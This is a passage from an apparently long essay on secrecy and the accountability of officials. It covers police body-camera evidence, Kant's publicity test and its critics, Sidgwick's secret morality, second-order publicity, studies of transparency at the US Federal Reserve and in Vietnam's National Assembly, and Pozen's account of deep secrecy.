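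Reviews of the whole literature are closer to the Washington results than to the Rialto results. *Body-Worn Cameras' Effects on Police Officers and Citizen Behavior* (Lum, Koper, Wilson and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, of which 26 measured force and 22 measured complaints, by the count in the College of Policing's *Body-worn cameras*. It found no clear or consistent effect on force. Complaints fell, but Lum and colleagues could not tell why. Officers may have behaved better, or people may have complained less once they knew a recording existed, some because their complaints would have been false and others because they thought the police would use the recording against them. The number of complaints is as ambiguous here as in Bentham's complaint book.

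Jefferys and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of police reforms, 10 of them on cameras. After reform, officers used force 11% less often than comparison groups and drew 18% fewer complaints. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the plausible range for force ran from a 25% fall to a 5% rise. These figures combine cameras with training and other measures, so they do not show the effect of cameras alone.

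The case for inspecting officials was always that it would restrain people who had not volunteered for it, so another of their results should worry its supporters. Force and complaints fell by 31% in the two studies where officers or departments had volunteered, but the average change was close to zero in the ten where participation was compulsory. Two studies are very few, and the two averages do not differ reliably.

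### Who controls the recording

Body cameras are an odd test of Bentham's idea because they leave out much of it. The camera films the person the officer is dealing with, not the officer. In most places the officer switches it on, and his department keeps the recording. A supervisor who reviews the footage inspects officers as Bentham's head keeper inspects the warders, but there is no equivalent of the visitors Bentham would have let into the prison.

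Officers' control over when their cameras record seems to matter. In 2016, Ariel and colleagues pooled ten trials and found that cameras had no overall effect on police use of force. When they separated the trials by how officers had used the cameras, force was 37% lower where officers followed the instruction to record every encounter, and 71% higher where they chose when to record. They made this comparison after the fact, and the trials did not randomly assign officers to follow the instruction. Police forces that can get their officers to record everything may also be better run in other ways. Still, Jefferys and colleagues also mention officers' discretion over recording as a possible reason why results differ so much from place to place.

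The officer in the first section stood to gain 1,000 from an unlawful search. His expected penalty was 840 without a camera and 1,400 if the force recorded and published every search. If he can turn the camera off first, his expected penalty falls back to 840 and he searches. Now suppose the force adds a penalty of 500 for every search without a recording, whatever happened during it. An unrecorded search then carries an expected penalty of 1,340, so he does not search. Bentham's duty to record works the same way. An official who must keep a journal commits an offence by leaving a page blank, even if nobody can prove what he would have written on it.

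Some police forces are moving that way. Cain (2026, *Do body cameras change police behaviour?*) reports that police in New South Wales promised in June 2026 to make recording compulsory whenever an officer uses force or a police power. The promise followed a television investigation into excessive force and a culture of covering it up.

A rule about when police cameras must record doesn't settle who may watch the recordings. When the police hold the only copy, they can release a recording within hours if it clears an officer and take months if it doesn't. Bentham's plan had clerks write their books in several copies at once, but someone who complains about a police search usually has to ask the police for the video.

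## Kant's publicity test

Kant proposed a test of political conduct that requires no disclosure, unlike Bentham's devices, which work only if somebody sees the books or the video. The test appears in the second appendix to *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), a short work written as a treaty, with articles that states would have to accept for peace to last. In the appendix he asks how politics can agree with morality, particularly the part that concerns people's rights. Zöller (2024), in *Republicity*, explains that Kant separated ethics, which concerns a person's inner attitude, from right, which concerns outward conduct that a state may enforce. Kant saw politics as the practical application of right, so a politician who wants to act morally has to find out whether his plans violate anyone's rights, and the publicity test is a way to do that.

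### The formula and the argument for it

Kant held that actions affecting the rights of other people are unjust "if their maxim is not consistent with publicness". A maxim is the principle on which a person acts, and "publicness" is the translator Jonathan Bennett's word for publicity. Because the test applies to maxims, it can allow secret acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person's private motives need not be fit for disclosure either.

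A maxim can fail Kant's test because disclosing it would defeat its purpose or because disclosing it would provoke opposition from everyone. Suppose border officers make a practice of refusing doubtful applications from people without lawyers, because such people seldom appeal. This maxim fails in both ways. If the officers announced it, applicants would look for lawyers and the officers would lose their advantage, and anyone who might one day have to apply would object.

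Kant's argument takes up less than a page. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. People can have rights only through justice.
2. Justice is conceivable only as something open to everyone's knowledge.
3. So whoever claims a right must be able to claim it publicly.
4. Some maxims do not allow this, because the person who holds one must keep it secret to succeed, or would inevitably arouse universal opposition by avowing it.
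5. If we can tell by reasoning alone that everyone would oppose a maxim, the only explanation is that it threatens everyone with injustice.
6. So actions on such a maxim are unjust.

Kant called the formula "transcendental," which Bennett takes to mean that we have to accept it because justice would be impossible without it. This is plausible for the first three steps, since it is hard to see how a claim could bind people who could never learn of it. But the fourth step is about plans rather than claims of right. People must be able to know a rule that binds them, but it does not follow that every plan for enforcing the rule must still work once they know about the plan. The police, for example, cannot announce a raid in advance. The next section discusses this difficulty and the legal philosopher David Luban's attempt to repair the test.

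The fifth step is incomplete. It explains why universal opposition would be a sign of injustice, but a single well-placed opponent can defeat a plan once it is disclosed. Kant gave no separate argument that self-defeat is a sign of injustice. He compared his principle to an axiom, which is certain but cannot be proved.

Kant's own notes separate the two kinds of failure. Novak (2025), in *Kant's principle of publicity, global governance, and international negotiations*, quotes two versions of the test that the Kant scholar K. R. Davis had picked out. The first concerns whether a plan would still work if made public: a maxim conflicts with public law if announcing it would make it impossible to act on. The second concerns what people would think of the person carrying out the plan, and tells people to act so that "if you were publicly seen, you would be respected, tolerated, and loved".

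### Rebels, rulers and neighbouring states

Kant applied the test to four cases. The first is whether a people may overthrow a tyrant by force. He granted that the tyrant has injured their rights and that they do him no injustice by deposing him, but he still thought it utterly wrong for them to rebel. He imagined the people founding a state and asking whether they dared to announce that they would sometimes rebel. If they reserve a right to use force against the ruler, they claim lawful power over him, and then he is not the ruler. If they and the ruler have equal power over each other, there is no state, which defeats their purpose. They would therefore have to hide their intention to rebel, which shows that it is unjust.

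The ruler can openly announce that he will put the ringleaders of any rebellion to death, even if they sincerely believe that he broke the basic law first. He loses nothing by saying so, because his power is irresistible. Kant thought we must assume such power in every state, because a ruler too weak to protect his subjects from one another has no right to command them. If the rebels win anyway, the deposed ruler becomes a subject. He may not rebel to recover his throne, but he need not fear punishment for how he governed.

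Kant found support for this in English history. In a 1793 essay, he remarked that the English constitution does not mention what the people may do if the king breaks the contract of 1688. The men who drove out James II pretended that he had abdicated, and Kant thought they could not have claimed a right to depose him without contradicting their own constitution.

Kant's argument against a right to rebel assumes that every state must have one supreme power that nobody may lawfully resist. Bentham rejected that assumption when he openly gave voters the power to remove ministers and judges. Kant could reply that the voters are then the supreme power, and that a vote is not a rebellion. But this reply concerns where sovereignty lies, and someone who thinks a people can reserve some power for itself would not think it self-defeating to announce this.

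The other three cases are about relations between states. In one, a state has promised another state aid, money or a province, and then its own survival is at stake. Kant asks whether its ruler may break the promise by claiming to have two roles. As sovereign he made the promise and answers to nobody in the state, but as its highest official he answers to the state and has to save it, so in that role he releases himself from the promise. Kant answers that if a ruler announced this policy, other states would avoid alliances with him or ally against him.

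In the next case, a neighbouring power grows strong enough to frighten the smaller states around it. They wonder whether they may attack it together before it has harmed them, because it could oppress them. If they announced this principle, the stronger power would attack first, and their alliance would give them little protection against an enemy who knew how to divide them.

In the last case, Kant asked whether a large state may absorb a smaller one that divides its territory, if the larger state cannot survive unless its lands are connected. The larger state could not safely announce this intention, because the small states would unite against it or other powers would fight it for the territory. Kant added that the injustice may be very great even though the victim is small.

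Most readers will agree with Kant about the last case and probably about the broken promise, but his reasons have little to do with the victims. The treaty-breaker fails the test because his partners would protect themselves, and the small powers fail because their neighbour would attack first. The large state may fail because its rivals want the same land, so greed rather than a sense of justice would defeat its plan. The results also depend on who is strong. The growing neighbour could announce that it would attack any alliance against it and lose nothing, like the ruler who threatens rebels.

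### What passing the test proves

Kant described his formula as merely negative, meaning that it helps us to recognise injustice but does not show that anything is just. He saw that an unjust maxim can survive publicity, since someone with decisively superior power has no need to conceal his plans. Suppose the applicants at the border have no right of appeal and nobody to take their side. The officers' unjust maxim would then pass the test, because they could announce that they refuse whomever they like and carry on doing so.

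Kant's publicity test is in one respect weaker than his general moral principle, the categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on maxims that they could also will to be universal laws. Novak describes the test as a variant of the categorical imperative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar comparison, but notes that a maxim that satisfies the categorical imperative is permissible, whereas one that passes the publicity test may still be wrong.

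Kant also proposed an affirmative formula, under which any maxim that needs publicity to achieve its aim agrees with both right and politics. He reasoned that such a maxim must suit the whole public's shared end, happiness, and that the proper task of politics is to make the public content. The maxim must also respect people's rights, because it succeeds only by removing their distrust. A free vaccination campaign is a reasonable example, because it fails if nobody hears of it or if people suspect a trick.

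But threats need publicity too. A dictator who wants to silence his critics by shooting a few of them has to let the others know. Kant infers that a policy that needs the public's attention also needs its trust, but terror needs only attention. Novak reports that Allen Wood reads the formula as covering policies that need publicity because they have to win the people's support. This makes the formula more plausible, since it excludes the dictator's threat, but a policy that most people support can still wrong the rest.

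Domingo García-Marzá objects that Kant wanted a test people could apply by reasoning alone, but the affirmative formula depends on real consequences and on the approval of a real public. Kant postponed explaining the formula and, according to García-Marzá, never returned to it.

Zöller reads the two formulas together as giving a necessary and sufficient condition for politics to agree with right, though he adds that they offer an overall assurance and no guarantee in each case. Even so, this seems too generous. A maxim that can survive publicity need not be one that depends on it, and many maxims lie between the two formulas:

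| If officials announce the maxim | Example | What Kant's formulas tell us |
|---|---|---|
| It fails | Absorbing a small neighbour that others would defend | The maxim is unjust |
| It works as well as it would in secret | Refusing applicants who have no appeal and no allies | Nothing |
| It works only because they announce it | Free vaccination | The maxim agrees with right and politics |

The middle row covers much of what a strong government does to people who cannot resist it, and they most need a check on officials.

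### Which public?

Kant's test involves an audience that he did not describe in the appendix. Davis argues that Kant used the word "public" for different groups in different works. In *What Is Enlightenment?* (1784) it means the people who read what scholars publish. In the publicity test, Davis thinks, it means an ideal public of rational people who set aside their private interests and consider the general interest. A real public might not condemn an injustice, as Novak points out, so its reaction could at best approximate the right answer.

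We also have to decide what it means for this audience to know a maxim. Luban distinguishes three degrees of publicity:

- **General knowledge:** each person knows the maxim or is able to find it out.
- **Mutual knowledge:** each person also knows that the others know.
- **Critical debate:** people actively discuss what they know.

The merchants in the section on Bentham's tribunal all knew of the governor's extortion (general knowledge), but they could not refuse together until each knew that the others knew (mutual knowledge). Kant's universal opposition presumably requires mutual knowledge too, if it means more than private disapproval.

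The critical debate reading sounds the most attractive, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that it fits Kant's text. The test excludes very little if a maxim passes whenever it is a suitable subject for debate, and the result depends on who takes part if the maxim must be accepted in a real debate.

The larger difficulty is that Kant's cases, unlike his formula, do not suit an ideal public. In his example, an alliance of frightened neighbours, or a rival that wants the same land, stops a large state from absorbing a small one. Davis's rational public would condemn the annexation but would have no army to prevent it.

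Both readings of the test have a drawback. With an ideal public, the results follow justice, but only because we have imagined people who already judge justly. Imagining this audience may still help an official by making him state his principle in terms a stranger could consider, but it does not tell him what the stranger ought to conclude. With a real public, the test is as easy to apply as Kant claimed, because we only have to predict what people would do, but the result depends as much on people's power to resist as on the injustice.

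*How transcendental are Kant's principles of public law?* (2016) also considers whether principles that Kant illustrated from experience can work by reason alone. It suggests that the examples either prompted his search for the principles or were meant for a certain kind of reader and political agent. It settles on a moderate reading of the principles as higher-order principles for making and enforcing laws. The suggestion about Kant's audience is helpful for understanding the four cases, because he could hope to get the attention of a ruler who does not care whether his plan is unjust but may still care that it would fail if anyone found out.

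### Rawls's publicity condition

The American philosopher John Rawls (1921–2002) used publicity to choose between principles of justice for a society's basic institutions. He thought we have strong reasons to prefer principles that can serve as a public standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such principles must meet three requirements. Their success must not depend on some people being ignorant of them. They must tell people clearly what to do, based on information they can get. And people must be able to verify, at least in the aggregate, whether others comply.

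Rawls wanted everyone in a society to know its rules, to know that the others know them, and so on, as if they had all agreed on the rules together. Luban calls this mutual knowledge. Kant's test doesn't require such knowledge to exist and concerns only what would happen if somebody disclosed a maxim. An action that fails Kant's test is unjust, while a principle that fails Rawls's condition is one we have reason to avoid.

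Suppose a tax authority adopts the rule that inspectors should audit whoever most deserves it. The rule passes Kant's test because announcing it would not defeat its purpose. But it does badly by Rawls's standard, because taxpayers cannot tell what it requires or whether inspectors follow it. If the authority instead audits one return in fifty at random, people can at least compare the number of audits with the number of returns. Rawls similarly argued that principles of justice should govern goods such as income and opportunities rather than welfare, partly because nobody can measure welfare accurately enough for citizens to apply a principle about it.

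The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected that justice can make demands too vague for anyone to verify. In Britain during the Second World War, everyone was expected to "do his bit", though nobody could have said exactly how much that was, and some people could not tell whether they were doing enough. Cohen thought good-faith efforts were enough. One reply is that a public standard matters more when people have to bear heavy burdens relative to the benefits, because they need to know what they owe and whether others are doing their share. This reply is even stronger for enforcers. Cohen's citizens were judging how much of their own comfort to give up, whereas an immigration officer decides what somebody else will lose, and that person cannot tell whether he is acting in good faith.

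### A question without an institution

In Luban's version of Kant's formula, officials ask themselves whether they could "still get away with this" if the public knew what they were doing and why. A border officer can do this at his desk in a minute. Novak cites the political theorist Simone Chambers, who finds it odd that a person can carry out a test of publicity in private, even alone. An official who fails the test or never thinks of it faces no penalty.

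Critics of officials can also apply Kant's publicity test. Beade's *La publicidad como criterio de justicia* treats Kant's principle as a standard for judging rulers' decisions. Suppose a journalist finds that border officers refuse far more people without lawyers than with them. She can ask the border service what principle it follows. If it won't answer, or its answer doesn't fit the figures, she has reason to keep investigating, though she has not proved anything.

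*Making the Ideal Real* (2016) finds a stronger demand in Kant, a moral duty not to keep our maxims secret. It opposes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's view that we may sometimes sidestep the moral law when we face evil, and argues that we should deal with evil through publicity. If Kant held that we have such a duty, he wanted people to actually disclose their principles, and the border service would owe the journalist an answer, though somebody would still have to enforce that duty.

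Luban connects the thought experiment to actual publicity. He argues that the best way to make sure officials form policies that could withstand publicity is to make it more likely that those policies will be made public. An official who expects a journalist to call has a reason to ask himself beforehand whether his policy could withstand publicity.

Bentham would have given journalists a register of complaints to read and voters the power to dismiss a minister. The closest Kant came to an institutional check was the freedom to publish. He thought philosophers would soon expose secretive politics if rulers dared to let them publish their own maxims. In *What Is Enlightenment?* he had argued that a person in a civil post must follow its rules while on duty, but should be free to criticise the state in print as a scholar. A border officer, for example, would have to apply a bad rule at work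 but could publish an article against it.

Kant later saw that a government could also use publicity to deceive. In an essay published in 1798, he accused the British government of "mendacious" publicity. The British believed Parliament limited their king. Kant thought the king had so much influence over its members that the two houses decided only what he wanted, and that they opposed him now and then to make Parliament look free. As evidence, he noted that the king had fought many wars without asking for the people's consent.

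Kant's test is very hard to apply to someone else. An official testing his own maxim at least knows what it is, but a critic often knows only the maxim the official has announced. An official who is abusing his power will announce one that passes.

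## Justified secrecy and open injustice

Kant's test can mislead even an honest official who states his maxim truthfully. Some fair plans would fail if people knew about them, and some cruel plans work perfectly well in public. There are four possibilities:

| | Just | Unjust |
|---|---|---|
| Survives disclosure | Police put a clearly marked speed camera outside a school. Drivers who know about it slow down, which is what the police want. | In 1952 the South African parliament made black people over sixteen carry a pass book that the police could demand to see. It published the law in full, and pass laws stayed in force until 1986. |
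| Does not survive disclosure | Detectives plan to search a gang's warehouse at dawn on Tuesday. If they announce it, the gang empties the warehouse on Monday. | A minister tells tax inspectors to audit people who give money to the opposition. If he announces it, the courts and the voters stop him. |

A publicity test gives the right answer about the speed camera and the audits, but it wrongly flags the warehouse and fails to detect the injustice of the pass law.

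### False alarms

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example similar to the warehouse case, in which a state plans an operation against the local mafia on a particular day. If the state's maxim includes the date, the state cannot announce the maxim without ruining the operation, but nobody would conclude that the operation is unjust.

Undercover work also depends on secrecy. An officer who joins a smuggling ring under a false name cannot tell the smugglers who he is, and he might die if somebody else told them. This case is less innocent than the raid, because the officer also deceives people around the ring who may have done nothing wrong.

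For surprise inspections to deter violations, the inspector has to publish the inspection policy but keep the date of each visit secret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a restaurant owner must spend 2,000 a year to keep his kitchen clean, or 50 to clean it for a single day, and that the fine for a dirty kitchen is 30,000. If the inspector announces the date of her visit, he will spend the 50 and clean only for that day. If she announces only that she will visit one restaurant in ten each year, chosen at random, a dirty kitchen will cost him an average of 3,000 a year in fines, which is more than he would spend to keep it clean.

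### Testing a more general maxim

The natural fix is to test the policy behind the plan. Police can announce that they search buildings without warning when a judge finds good reason to expect evidence of a crime. Most people would accept that policy, and announcing it wouldn't reveal Tuesday's search to the gang. The inspector and the undercover officer can defend their secrecy in the same way.

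But Luban pointed out that the more specifically we describe a maxim, the more likely it is that disclosure would defeat it. Nothing in Kant's formula tells us how specific to be. The minister who audits his opponents could describe what he is doing in at least three ways:

1. Audit people who give money to the opposition.
2. Audit people who give large sums to political causes.
3. Audit people whose affairs call for a closer look.

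He could not announce the first maxim. He might be able to announce the second, and hardly anyone would object to the third, yet the same people could receive the same letters under all three. A policy of using false identities to investigate serious threats could probably be announced too. British undercover officers who infiltrated protest groups under such a policy deceived women into long relationships, for which the Metropolitan Police apologised in 2015.

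The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how far this can go. Suppose courts really exist to keep the peace, but people accept rulings more readily if they believe the courts are pursuing justice. The courts could not announce this without losing the benefit. According to the encyclopedia, they could announce a broader principle, that an institution with one legitimate goal may let people think it has another. This argument seems too quick, since anyone who read the principle would presumably start to wonder about the courts. But it shows how easily careful drafting can get a policy of deception through the publicity test, or very nearly.

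Rawls's publicity condition counts against the minister's third maxim, as it did against auditing whoever most deserves it. But it also counts against many rules that leave honest officials some discretion.

### Luban's reply

According to a note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an objector asked Luban why the mere fact that publicity would defeat a maxim should count as a moral objection to it. Luban replied that it does not always count, and that defeat by disclosure is a sign of injustice only if people would oppose the plan at least partly on justified moral grounds.

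Some just policies would meet resistance if officials announced them. A gang warned of a lawful search would empty its warehouse to escape it, and a restaurant owner warned of an inspection would clean up for a day to save money, so neither reaction counts against the plan. If a minister audits the opposition's donors to punish them for their politics, their resistance is justified and does count against the audits. Opposition also counts for little if people reject a policy merely because it is complicated or asks a lot of them.

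Luban's reply also reduces the need to generalise. Once we ignore the gang's reaction, the police can test the plan exactly as they mean to carry it out, including the date. The minister then has no excuse for using a vaguer description, and we can hold him to the first of his three maxims.

To use the test this way, we need to know which objections are justified. Kant offered it as an easy way to find out whether a plan is unjust, but we now need a fair idea of the answer before we can use it. The test still does some good, because it makes an official think about who would object and what they would say. But it cannot settle a dispute about whether an objection is a good one.

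### Wrongs done in the open

Luban's reply concerns opposition that would defeat a plan, so it does not help when the opposition is too weak to do that. Kant conceded this gap in the test.

The Greek historian Thucydides described a clear case. In 416 BC, Athens sent envoys to demand that the small island of Melos submit. The envoys made no claim to justice and said that the strong do what they can and the weak put up with it. The secrecy came from the Melian leaders, who kept the envoys from speaking to the people. The Melians refused, hoping that Sparta would save them, but no help came. The Athenians killed the men they captured and enslaved the women and children. Athens could announce its plan because, unlike the large state in Kant's example, it had no rival willing to stop it.

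The South African pass law did not depend on surprise either. It had to be publicized, since people needed to know about the pass book in order to carry it. Its name, the Natives (Abolition of Passes and Co-ordination of Documents) Act, was misleading, but anyone could read what it required. Black South Africans protested against it in large numbers, so their objections were as public as the law. However, they had almost no say in electing the parliament that passed it, and many of those who did approved of it.

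An ideal public would have rejected the pass law at once, but the government answered only to the voters it had.

### Sidgwick's secret morality

The English utilitarian Henry Sidgwick (1838–1900) argued in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) that secrecy can make right an action that would otherwise be wrong.

Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. It would be a disaster if everybody lied, or if nobody had children. Society can openly permit celibacy because most people would still want to marry, but it cannot openly permit lying because people would become less reluctant to lie. So a utilitarian who finds that a particular lie does more good than harm may tell it, but he should not publicise that he thinks it right.

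An immigration officer could reason the same way. A man without papers asks to enter the country to see his dying mother. Letting him in does him a great deal of good and almost no harm. But if the officer announced the exception, hundreds of people would make the same claim, and the service would have to investigate or refuse them all. On Sidgwick's view, the officer may be right to let the man in and keep quiet about it.

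Sidgwick added that his view about secrecy "should itself be kept comparatively secret." He thought it might even be best for ordinary people to reject doctrines suitable only for "an enlightened few". The philosopher Bernard Williams called this kind of view Government House utilitarianism, after the residences of colonial governors. Luban calls Sidgwick's version "conspiratorial", because the few also conceal that they are concealing anything.

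Kant's test does not clearly exclude even this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a utilitarian could state his maxim as "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal". This maxim does not mention secrecy, and an ideal public might find it plausible enough not to reject it unanimously.

Luban's main objection is that even if only a few people are wise, they may not be the few who govern. Before trusting officials with a secret morality, we would need to look at how a society selects them, and the selection might be no better than chance. Bentham's idea of sinister interest strengthens this objection, because an officer who can make secret exceptions for men with dying mothers can also make them for his cousins, and outsiders watching people walk through the gate could not tell the difference.

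Sidgwick thought that secrecy was needed because of the public's limitations, and that a community of enlightened utilitarians could do without secret exceptions to the rule against lying. Adrian Piper argued that even such a community might have grounds for secrecy, because people could not rely on promises when making plans if everyone knew that others would keep them only when the utilitarian calculation favoured it.

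Many philosophers think a moral theory is defective if its followers cannot openly teach it. Eggleston (2013) argues in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition* that this requirement begs the question and is unreasonably demanding. He may be right about moral theories, since people might behave better if they didn't know the truth about morality. But that wouldn't mean we should let officials use force on principles that nobody else may examine. Even if the immigration officer was right to let the man in, a service that allows secret exceptions loses its means of catching officers who abuse them.

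### Deciding in public what to keep secret

Sidgwick would hide both the exception and the policy of making exceptions. The American political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson would let officials keep some things secret as long as the reasons for secrecy are open to public debate. This is second-order publicity, meaning open debate and decision about what may be kept secret, by whom and for how long. For example, voters can debate whether police should use unmarked cars without learning which cars are unmarked.

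Thompson set out the idea of second-order publicity in "Democratic Secrecy" (1999). Democracy requires officials to account for what they do, but publicity would undermine some policies that citizens would probably agree to if they could. Second-order publicity is meant to give citizens the chance to agree to such policies.

Freedom-of-information laws put part of this into practice. A legislature debates the grounds on which officials may withhold documents, such as defence, personal privacy and trade secrets, and officials then apply them to particular requests. Officials can also delay disclosure or limit it to certain people. Legislative debate improves on asking an official to imagine a general maxim on his own, because other people take part and can attach conditions, such as requiring a judge's approval for each raid or making the inspector publish last year's inspection dates.

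The problem of generality remains. People who agree that the government may withhold whatever would harm national security are probably thinking of troop movements. They have not agreed to hide an embarrassing report filed under the same heading, and they cannot find out how often this happens. Debate also works badly when discussing a secret would reveal it, as when officials refuse to confirm that a record exists. And a majority may vote for secrecy about how the police treat a minority it dislikes.

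Thompson also claimed that some of the best reasons for secrecy come from the same democratic values that count against it. Mokrosinska (2018), in *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy*, objects that he does not show this. His reason for openness is accountability, while his reasons for secrecy are that it is sometimes necessary and that second-order publicity can make it acceptable. She suggests he may be relying on hypothetical consent, the idea that citizens would agree if asked.

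Mokrosinska proposes a different link between openness and secrecy. Suppose people have a human right to the information they need to run their own lives. They will disagree about what this includes, since some will want to know about electronic surveillance and others will not care. In a democracy, the legislature has to settle what the right covers, and in doing so it also decides what officials may withhold.

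Mokrosinska finds support in a 2013 judgment of the European Court of Human Rights. Serbia's information commissioner had ordered the country's intelligence agency to release information to a campaign group, and the agency refused. The court held that the refusal violated the group's human rights. Mokrosinska takes this to mean that the court relied on Serbian law to determine what those rights covered.

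The weakness of this approach is that it lets the state set the limits of a right that people hold against the state. The Serbian group won because its own country's commissioner had sided with it. On this account, a legislature that wrote broad exemptions for its intelligence agency would simply be giving its citizens a smaller right.

Some writers defend state secrecy as a kind of privacy. Alan Westin argued in 1967 that governments, like individuals, need relief from constant scrutiny, and the legal scholar Andrew Murray revived the idea after WikiLeaks published classified American documents. Mokrosinska's *Why states have no right to privacy* (2018) rejects this view because a right to privacy could let a state escape accountability. Citizens can demand oversight of secrets, but they have a much weaker claim to oversee private matters, which are nobody else's business.

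She argues instead that a democratic state's right to rule includes a "content-independent" right to keep secrets, meaning one that does not depend on the merits of each decision. We normally accept that a democratic law can bind people who think it a bad law, and she extends this to decisions to classify information. This explains why a citizen might have to respect a secret he has not examined, but it doesn't help him find out whether the secret hides an abuse.

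### Candour behind closed doors

Secrecy can protect plans from the people they target. Another common argument for it is that people trying to reach a decision think better together when nobody is listening.

Elster argues that speaking in public makes selfish people sound principled, an effect he calls the civilizing force of hypocrisy. He thinks they may come to believe what they say, because it is uncomfortable to keep saying one thing and thinking another. But Nina Eliasoph found that activists talked about justice and the common good in private and referred more to their own interests in public. Christian Joerges and Jürgen Neyer found public-spirited discussion in EU committees that most people have never heard of.

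Simone Chambers separates the question of whether publicity makes speakers offer reasons that appeal to everyone from the question of whether it makes those reasons better, which Elster's argument tends to treat as one. Publicity may broaden the appeal of reasons, but it can also make them shallower. A legislator in a closed committee might say that a search power would ruin relations with one neighbourhood, and explain why. On television she might say that we must keep our streets safe, which appeals to more people but gives hardly any reason for her position.

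Elster argued that an assembly writing a constitution should combine secrecy with publicity, with committees meeting in private, where members can discuss things seriously, and the full assembly meeting in public. Complete secrecy encourages members to trade favours, while complete publicity encourages them to show off.

The best evidence on how publicity affects candour comes from the US central bank. The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, had recorded its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes. Members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, most of them learned that staff had kept transcripts all along. The bank soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after five years, and members assumed it would publish new ones too. The chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned Congress that publication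 would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2017), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, compared what 19 members said in the four years before the discovery and the four years after it. In the part of the meeting where members debate what to do about interest rates, the average member made these changes:

| What the average member did in the policy debate | Change after 1993 |
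|---|---|
| Words spoken | up 29.9% |
| Separate statements | down 15.7% |
| Questions asked | down 29.4% |
| Numbers cited | up 44.6% |

The members seem to have started giving longer, prepared speeches and talking to each other less, roughly as Greenspan feared. But the comparison has problems because the economy changed over those eight years and the bank began to edit the transcripts lightly, which may have removed short interjections.

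Hansen and colleagues therefore compared newer members with more experienced ones at the same meetings. Newer members have more need to build a reputation, so publicity should affect them more. In the discussion of the state of the economy, for which members prepare in advance, the newer members used more figures and covered more topics. In the policy debate, where members react to the chairman's proposal, they interjected less, covered fewer topics and used less dissenting language. Publicity seems to have made them work harder before the meeting and conform more during it.

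Hansen and colleagues compared the two effects by measuring how much each member influenced the topics that colleagues later discussed. Newer members became more influential after 1993, particularly with Greenspan. The researchers conclude that the benefit of better preparation was at least as important as the harm from conformity. That is plausible, but influence over topics is an indirect measure and doesn't show that the committee set interest rates better.

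This evidence is about people who are still making up their minds. It may justify letting a police force draft its search policy in private, but it does not justify hiding the searches themselves, because officers carrying out a search are no longer trying out ideas.

### When the wrong people are watching

Publicity exposes an official to everyone who can punish him, and some of them may have more power to do so than the public. Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012), in *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, tested the effects of publicity in a one-party state. They studied 463 delegates to Vietnam's National Assembly and chose 144 at random. Working with a leading online newspaper, they gave each of the 144 a web page with transcripts and scorecards of their activity in the assembly.

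The study focused mainly on the sessions where delegates question ministers. Most delegates never speak in them, but the questions can be sharp. A transport minister once resigned after failing to defend his role in a corruption scandal. The party allows some criticism because it learns from the criticism, but it would rather the public didn't see its leaders embarrassed.

On average, the web pages had no detectable effect. But where about 8% of people subscribed to the internet, as in the two largest cities, delegates with pages asked fewer questions and criticised ministers over 12% less than other delegates did. Delegates with pages were also 10% less likely to win re-election in 2011. Malesky and colleagues found no sign that voters had turned against these delegates. The leadership had mostly either declined to renominate them or put them in districts that were harder to win.

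The adverse effect on questioning appeared only when the researchers took internet access into account, and provinces with more internet access differ from others in many ways. Anderson's World Bank working paper, *Sunshine works*, disputes their reading of the experiment. But the result fits the five-step argument if we consider who punishes the delegates. Somebody disclosed what the delegates did, somebody judged it, and some delegates lost their seats as a result. Publicity discouraged them from criticising the government.

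Bentham wanted assemblies to meet in public, but he generally favoured secret ballots in elections, because an open vote can expose the voter to pressure from a private interest opposed to the public's. A landlord who knows how his tenants voted can evict the ones who voted against him. A secret ballot also makes votes harder to buy, since the buyer can't check how the seller voted.

The philosopher Brian Kogelmann extends this reasoning to representatives. Michael Munger, reviewing his book for the Independent Institute, sums up its conclusion as "democracy thrives in darkness". Lobbyists can watch how a legislator votes as easily as her constituents can, and they are often better organised. But constituents who cannot see her votes lose their best means of judging her. That loss is much greater where they can remove her from office than it would have been in Vietnam.

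## Deep secrets and secret law

Voters can debate whether police should use unmarked cars because they know such cars exist, but they cannot debate a practice they have never thought of. In 1988 the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele, writing about contracts and other private dealings, called a secret deep if the person it is kept from has no idea there is anything to find out, and shallow if she knows that someone is withholding something. Gutmann and Thompson later applied the distinction to governments.

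### How deep a secret is

Governments blur this line, because some officials know all about a programme, others have heard a rumour, and the public knows nothing. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, therefore treats depth as a matter of degree and measures it with four questions:

1. How many people know that the secret exists?
2. What sorts of people are they?
3. How much do they know?
4. How soon do they find out?

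Who knows a secret can matter more than how many people know it. Pozen imagines a plot by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) to kill a foreign prime minister. If fifty more CIA officers learned of it, they would probably keep quiet, since they share the plotters' training and loyalties. A few Justice Department lawyers might try to stop it, because their job is to enforce the law, which forbids assassination. Timing also matters, because outsiders can influence a plan only before officials carry it out. A plot revealed the day after the killing was still a deep secret while outsiders could have stopped it.

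Two American examples lie far apart on this scale. One is President George W. Bush's decision, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, to let the National Security Agency (NSA) monitor some calls and emails between the United States and other countries without the court orders that a 1978 law required. The other is the budget of the intelligence agencies, most of which Congress approves without publishing it.

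| | Wiretapping without court orders, 2001–2005 | The intelligence budget |
|---|---|---|
| How many know the secret exists | A small circle | Anyone who follows politics |
| What sorts of people | White House and NSA officials, a few congressional leaders and very few Justice Department lawyers | Officials in many agencies and members of Congress from both parties |
| How much outsiders know | Nothing, and the published law suggested that it wasn't happening | Roughly what the money is for and, since 2007, the total |
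| How soon they find out | After four years, from the *New York Times* | Every year |

Pozen calls the wiretapping programme a remarkably deep secret. He does not think the budget is an especially deep one, although the public can read very little of it.

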